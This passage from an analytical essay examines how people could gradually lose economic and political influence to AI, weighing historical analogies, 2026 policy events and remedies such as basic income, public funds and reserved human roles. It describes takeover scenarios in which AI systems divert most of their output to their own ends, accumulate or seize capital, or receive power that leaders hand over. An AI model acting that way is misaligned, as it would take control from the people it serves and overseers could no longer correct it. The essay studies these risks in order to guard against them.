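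Two of Kulveit's co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, also took part in the exchange. One reply to Davidson was that leaders might give up control knowingly. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI then take over the domain and do as it pleased. Once some leaders took such deals, others would have to follow or fall behind. Leaders who wanted to cooperate might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Another reply was that politicians already choose bad advisers when good ones are available, so honest AI would be of little use to leaders who did not want to listen.

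Davidson objected that a leader with fully aligned AI could hand power to a system that represented her interests. The response was that safe AI may perform worse than unsafe AI, in which case competition could keep people from using safe AI even when it was available. This narrowed the disagreement, since Davidson accepts that competition could push people to rely on AI that is not aligned well enough.

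Davidson also built his own, stronger version of the scenario. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of senior people who would all have to cooperate. To keep up, each uses AI that returns a little value but diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends. People who profit from this adopt beliefs that justify it, and companies stop offering AI that contradicts those beliefs. Davidson found this coherent but unlikely, partly because he expects companies' own employees to want truthful AI.

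Neither side expects ordinary workers to keep their influence just because AI is obedient. It matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future whether a few hundred owners and officials would also lose control, but it matters less for a worker whom no institution needs. Davidson adds that a gradual loss leaves time to respond, so much of the work on it can wait. That holds only if people can still respond later, and in the last row of the table they lose that ability.

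### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from organizations that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had a lot of influence over what they charged and could spend the money. The agency still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls the rates or the revenue.

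A reader of the exchange objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688, American colonists rebelled against George III, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. After that, British kings had good reason to give way to Parliament peacefully. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest, which is closer to the traditional fear of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

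The objection is right about how Parliament won, but much of the monarchy's later loss of power was gradual. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no monarch has done so since, although the law still allows it. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment. When William IV dismissed his government in 1834, the replacement could not win votes in the House of Commons, and the ministers he had removed were back within months. Nobody had to threaten him with execution, because he had already lost the ability to govern without a parliamentary majority, although he discovered this only when he tried.

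The example therefore supports Kulveit's claim that titles can outlast power, but it does not show that power can disappear without a fight. It also differs from the AI case because the power was taken by other people, who had wanted it for generations. An AI that served an institution might not want power, so people would have no obvious opponent to resist.

Another reader suggested that ideas had helped, because the best writers were mostly commoners and some aristocrats came to agree with them. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire even though he mocked it, since no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI may change this by making witty writing easy to produce. If 1% of AI-written material defended human control and the rest opposed it, the 1% could still be just as entertaining, and people could choose it. This is a reason for hope about culture, provided that recommendation software shows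 people that material.

### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' gradual scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse, and for describing a society that slides toward disaster without serious opposition. In the model above, that would mean setting c close to zero.

Jedlička expects people to organize against AI. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has so far included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize than weavers did. Jedlička imagines society dividing into "AI-loyalists," whose jobs depend on the industry,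 and radicals who have lost work or freedom to it.

Expectations can also change events before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A prediction that AI will take over could instead provoke laws or protests that prevent the takeover. Jedlička calls a break caused by expectations a "social singularity," as distinct from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's stronger job protections and welfare systems may soften the shock, while China's government can control both AI and public debate about it.

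This is a good criticism of any forecast that treats people as passive, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Britain sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters did better. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, even though the authorities imprisoned or transported many of the rioters. Jedlička himself warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Resistance also depends on the conditions discussed earlier, because strikes work best while employers still need workers, and riots work best while police can refuse orders. If people wait until the harm is obvious, their most effective methods may no longer work.

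### Political money and new laws in 2026

According to Deck (2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The increase is so large mainly because the practice is new; the ratio implies that spending in 2024 was only about $60,000. About 90% of the 2026 ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

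In one count, more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes this partly to a patchwork of state laws. The ads are a sign that campaigns need fewer actors and film crews, but they do not show that campaigns need fewer voters. Without AI, most of the money spent on AI ads would probably have paid for conventional ones.

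Political spending by the AI industry fits the reinforcing loop more closely. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a political network called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides, but both sums came from companies and investors made rich by technology, and few groups of workers could spend as much.

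There was also corrective feedback. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The bans preserve some of children's sources of learning other than AI, though students can still use chatbots at home.

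States have also passed AI laws despite the industry's money. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws show that legislators can still act against rich companies, but the penalties are small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

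The bans and laws address harms that people can easily see or imagine, such as children letting a chatbot do their homework or an AI system causing a disaster. None addresses a slow loss of bargaining power. This fits Sahoo's argument that governments act on visible problems and neglect gradual ones, and suggests that correction may be strong in some areas and nearly absent in others.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

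The idea of deliberately giving up control to AI became a public controversy in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned against a loss of "agency and control," according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

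Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his past remarks about turning life-critical decisions over to AI, which the Axios report had also cited.

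Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it complete tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, will often save lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, both to limit job losses and to restrict its ability to build more powerful systems without people. All three executives lead businesses that sell AI to do work people now do, so their statements about human control are weaker evidence than the decisions their products leave to people.

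Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let a well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake. Krueger and Duvenaud's side of the exchange worried instead that the belief in handing over power quickly would spread because it suited those competing to do so. The November dispute is mild evidence against that, since the leaders of three large AI developers all thought it wise to reject the idea in public.

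Amodei's distinction is less clear for a government than for a car. A legislature could use AI to draft bills, estimate their cost and decide who qualifies for benefits. These are all tasks, and elected members would still vote on every bill, much as the king still assents to every act of Parliament.

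## What could give people influence when their work is not needed

Most proposals for protecting people from automation would give them money, but money brings influence only under certain conditions. In the bargaining formula, people receive more when they add more to what an institution produces, or when u, what they can get on their own, rises. Income that nobody can take away raises u. A payment that the government can stop raises neither u nor what people add, because they could lose it in a dispute where they need it. A proposal's effect on influence therefore depends on whether it gives people something they can withhold and others need, or only an income that others can stop.

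### Why pensioners do well

Retired people look like a counterexample because they produce little for the market, yet many democracies treat them well. The OECD's *Incomes of older people* puts the average income of people over 65 in member countries at 87% of the population average, about 5 points higher than in 2000. Public payments supply 56% of that income. But in South Korea, people over 65 have only 68% of the average income, and the OECD's *Old age income poverty* reports that 17.2% of people over 75 in member countries are poor.

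One explanation for pensioners' influence is that they vote. An article in The Political Quarterly argues that where older voters dominate, parties can win only by putting good pensions and low inflation ahead of growth and employment. Another article in the same journal replies that older voters also care about other generations. Four in ten British pensioners want more spending on education, while only three in ten want more on pensions.

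But governments that do not need votes pay pensions too. *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2002) found that democracies spent about the same share of GDP on pensions as nondemocracies with similar incomes and populations, or slightly less. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, by the same economists, compared 142 countries and found no difference in how much governments redistributed. However, *The Autocratic Welfare State*, which follows 140 countries from the 1880s, found that autocracies were just as likely to have pensions but covered fewer people, and used the money to keep the loyalty of groups they relied on. *The authoritarian welfare state and the historical emergence of old-age pensions* (2020) found that the first pension programs covered more people in democracies but paid more generous benefits in nondemocracies.

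Generous pensions therefore do not require votes, though votes seem to affect who gets them. These studies cannot show whether votes alone would be enough, because every country studied still needed workers.

Pensioners have advantages besides votes. Most paid into the system for decades and can say they earned their pensions. Many have working children, who might have to support them if the pension stopped. Work, including some by younger relatives in the same home, supplies 27% of older people's household income. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* offers two more reasons for pensioners' influence: retired people give up less income when they spend time lobbying, and nearly everyone expects to grow old.

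After full automation, people who had never worked would have no past contributions to point to and no working relatives to speak up for them. They would still have votes and free time, but so do long-term unemployed people today, and in the United States those without children get almost no federal cash once their unemployment insurance runs out. The long-term unemployed, however, are a minority that most workers don't expect to join. If nearly everyone lost their work, the jobless would be the majority, and their votes would count for much more. The pensioner example is therefore mildly encouraging for democracies, and more encouraging about payments to everyone than about payments to the unemployed.

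### Cash payments

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. If AI made the world vastly richer, paying for one would be easy. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. The gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth after their wealth had doubled 16 times, which would take four years in an economy that doubled every three months.

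Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally improved people's well-being without making them work much less, but that no country has adopted one permanently. The trials do not test whether a government would keep paying people it did not need. One trial shows how easily payments can end. In 2017 Ontario, Canada, began a three-year trial that paid about 4,000 people on low incomes. The party that won the 2018 election had said it would let the trial finish, but it announced the cancellation about a month after taking office.

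A government can also let a payment grow more slowly than the economy. Suppose a basic income starts at 30% of all capital income and grows by 3% a year, while capital income grows by 10%. After 20 years, the payment buys 80% more than it did at the start, but it has fallen to 8% of capital income. Growiec and colleagues would prevent this by tying the payment to capital income, though they expect owners of capital to lobby against the link.

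Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should adopt a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early helps only if a law is harder to repeal than to pass. Most taxes and benefits are legally no harder to repeal than to pass, but a payment that reaches most voters gives them a reason to defend it, and their defense works only while elections still decide who governs.

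### Public funds and citizen dividends

A public fund holds shares and other assets for a whole population. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for AI. Companies that received major public research grants, computing power or contracts would hand over 1% to 5% of their equity, and part of the returns would go to citizens as dividends. Nobody has tried this, so the evidence comes from funds that save oil money.

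Alaska's voters have kept a yearly payment to residents going but have not preserved its value. In 1976, they voted to add a fund to the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into it, and the government may not spend the principal. Nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982. In a 1999 vote, about 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. But the constitution does not protect the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The state's supreme court upheld the veto, and legislators have since decided the amount each year. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first, although prices had more than tripled.

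Norway's much larger fund pays no dividend. The government spends part of the returns through its ordinary budget, under a guideline that limits withdrawals over time to about 3% of the fund's value a year. The guideline is not legally binding, and has probably lasted because the main parties support it and because Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. The fund invests only abroad, which suggests how a country without AI companies could own part of foreign ones. But it buys mainly listed shares, so it would miss much of the growth of companies that stayed private.

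From 1995, Colombia's fund required local governments in oil-producing towns and oil ports to save part of their royalties when these rose above a threshold. In *The Effectiveness of Natural Resources Funds*, Ome, Giles Alvarez and colleagues (2026) compared these towns with others that received royalties between 2000 and 2010. A 1% increase in royalties raised spending on buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by 0.2% in towns outside the fund, but had no such effect in towns that belonged to it. The fund did not change how towns spent royalties on other kinds of investment, and royalties did not affect operating costs in either group.

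Lawmakers repeatedly loosened the fund's rules. A 2000 law let towns withdraw extra money to repay debts, a 2002 law let them spend what was left over on local projects, and a 2012 law began to close the fund. The 2000 law came when oil prices were high and the fund was filling up, which is the kind of period a savings rule is meant for.

In principle, a public fund has leverage over companies, since it can sell their shares or vote against their directors. But the fund's managers make those decisions, and citizens can influence the managers only through the government. A fund also has to acquire its assets early, while the state can still afford to buy them or is still strong enough to demand them from companies.

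### Owning AI capital

People could instead own shares in their own names, which would be harder for a government to take than a yearly payment would be to cut. But Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reports that 42% of Americans held no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate, typically a home, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and it would gain little from automation. Small investors can also rarely buy into private companies, which have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

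Once work no longer pays, people who start with no wealth may never catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes will grow at the same rate and the gaps between them will never close. Trammell expects the gaps to widen, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies. He concludes that a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

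Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose control of the economy even if they owned all the capital at the start. He compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost its dominance over the next 100 to 200 years. Factories and railroads outgrew farmland, and much of the growth came from new companies that outsiders could not easily invest in. Some of these companies needed little outside money because they could fund their expansion from their profits.

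Landlords also could not capture all the gains from industry on their land. A lord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus. He could not tell what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own wealth from gains that human owners similarly fail to capture, because AI managers will know far more about a business than the people who own it.

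Small losses of this kind accumulate. Suppose the economy doubles in each round of growth, and each time the original owners keep 90% of their previous share. After ten rounds, they own 35% of the economy, but they are 357 times richer because the economy is 1,024 times larger. Millidge thinks people could live very well during this process, which he expects to take decades or centuries.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests having AI invest people's money, which answers part of this argument. An aristocrat who knew nothing about steam engines may have missed the best investments, but an owner with a good AI adviser would not have to. Davidson also doubts that competition would lead to AI systems owning capital. A company can let its AI make money unsupervised and still keep the profits for its human shareholders.

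The aristocracy is an imperfect comparison. Other people overtook the dukes, whereas AI systems can reduce humanity's share of wealth only if they can own property or control it so completely that its owners cannot get it back. The aristocracy also declined slowly. The historian William Rubinstein found that landowners made up about half of Britain's richest men until around 1880. Davidson's answer is convincing about how people could choose investments, as long as their advisers are loyal, but it doesn't help people with nothing to invest.

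Withholding capital gives people influence only if companies need their money. An AI company that pays for its own expansion would be barely affected if small investors refused to buy its shares. Shareholder voting rights could give people more influence, but only if many small owners used them together.

Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal ownership stake. Growiec and colleagues say people must not be able to sell these stakes, because a few buyers would otherwise end up with most of them. When Russia began giving nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992, many people sold theirs for a little cash. But people who cannot sell their shares also cannot threaten to sell them, so they need votes in the company to have any influence over it. Timing matters more for shares than for cash payments, because people have to acquire the shares before wages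 fall and existing owners grow too powerful to tax.

### Which policies survive full automation

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies at different levels of automation. In their model, production requires both hardware, such as computers and robots, and thought, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do every essential task, thought becomes abundant and hardware limits production, so hardware owners eventually receive nearly all income.

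Revenue from a token tax would shrink relative to the economy whether or not production still needs people, because AI software earns a shrinking share of income either way. A tax on capital, including computers and robots, would keep raising revenue. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposes that governments cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, sell permits to build them and share out the proceeds. Companies would pay before they built anything, which would make the charge harder to evade.

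The last column of the table extends the comparison to an economy in which AI owns or controls a growing share of the capital.

| Policy | Lasting effect on inequality among people | If AI owns or controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads both ownership and income | Covers only what people still own |
| Basic income from a capital tax | Spreads income | Works only if the state can make AI pay |
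| Basic income from permits | Spreads income | Works only if the state can stop unlicensed building |
| Basic income from a consumption tax | Spreads income, but less | Raises little if AI uses most output itself |
| Basic income from a token tax | None | None |

If AI systems seized the capital, Growiec and colleagues think every one of these policies would become irrelevant.

The result for token taxes depends on AI software becoming cheap. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best model could keep charging high prices, and a token tax would then keep raising money. The comparison also measures inequality, not influence. A state that taxed away all capital income and paid everyone the same amount would score extremely well, even if nobody outside the government had any say in what it did.

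### Votes and constitutional limits

A vote gives people something to withhold, because politicians need it and voters can give it to a rival. Millidge expects people's political power to last longer than their economic power, and he thinks welfare states will pass on some of the new wealth. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, which could, for example, read every bill and warn its user about a hidden cut to her dividend.

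A vote gives people influence only if officials count it and losing candidates leave office. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred US states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Southern states later got around it with poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment stayed in the Constitution, but the federal government did little to enforce it in the South until the 1960s. Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers throughout this period, so people can lose the vote even while others need their work.

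Constitutional limits therefore help most when they give somebody the means to enforce them. For example, the law might require the courts and the main opposition party to approve any change to a military AI's instructions, and require the system to be built so that no change takes effect without both approvals. Either could then block a president who tried to change the instructions to use the system against voters. Such limits have to come early, because a leader who already controls an obedient automated army has no reason to accept them.

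### Roles reserved for people

Laws can also reserve certain jobs for people. New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949. The rule has lasted partly because many voters like it and gas stations cannot move abroad. Such rules are harder to keep where foreign rivals can ignore them. Suppose one country reserves so many jobs for people that its economy grows by 3% a year, while a rival that automates freely grows by 6%. If the two economies start equal, the first is 56% as large as the second after 20 years. If both countries spend the same share of output on defense, the first country's military budget is also 56% as large.

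Millidge proposes a narrower restriction that would let AI do most work but reserve long-term planning and independent action for people. It would ban AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction. He thinks this would sacrifice little, because companies have more use for obedient AI than for independent AI. He admits that companies might still give AI more autonomy one step at a time, and suggests that laws requiring human oversight could prevent this.

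Davidson would let well-aligned AI take on human roles. He compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a 10-year-old making big decisions. If he is right about the difference in ability, reserving a role for a person means accepting worse decisions to preserve that person's power to refuse.

Requiring human participation is most worthwhile in roles where the power to refuse matters a great deal and speed does not. In 1670 an English jury refused to convict the Quaker preacher William Penn of unlawful assembly, even though the court locked the jurors up without food. The court then fined them, and one juror, Edward Bushel, went to prison rather than pay. A higher court freed him and ruled that judges could not punish jurors for their verdicts. After that, a government that wanted to imprison its critics needed jurors to agree. An automated economy could keep human juries at very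 little cost.

War is a much harder case. A soldier who must approve every shot can refuse to fire on protesters, but she may be too slow to stop a swarm of drones. A country could allow automatic defense against incoming weapons and still require human consent before its forces attacked people, especially its own citizens. Even this rule could put the country at a disadvantage against an enemy that didn't follow it, so the rule would be easier to keep if rival countries agreed to it and could check each other's compliance. Governments would have to reach that agreement while their armies still had enough people to carry it out.
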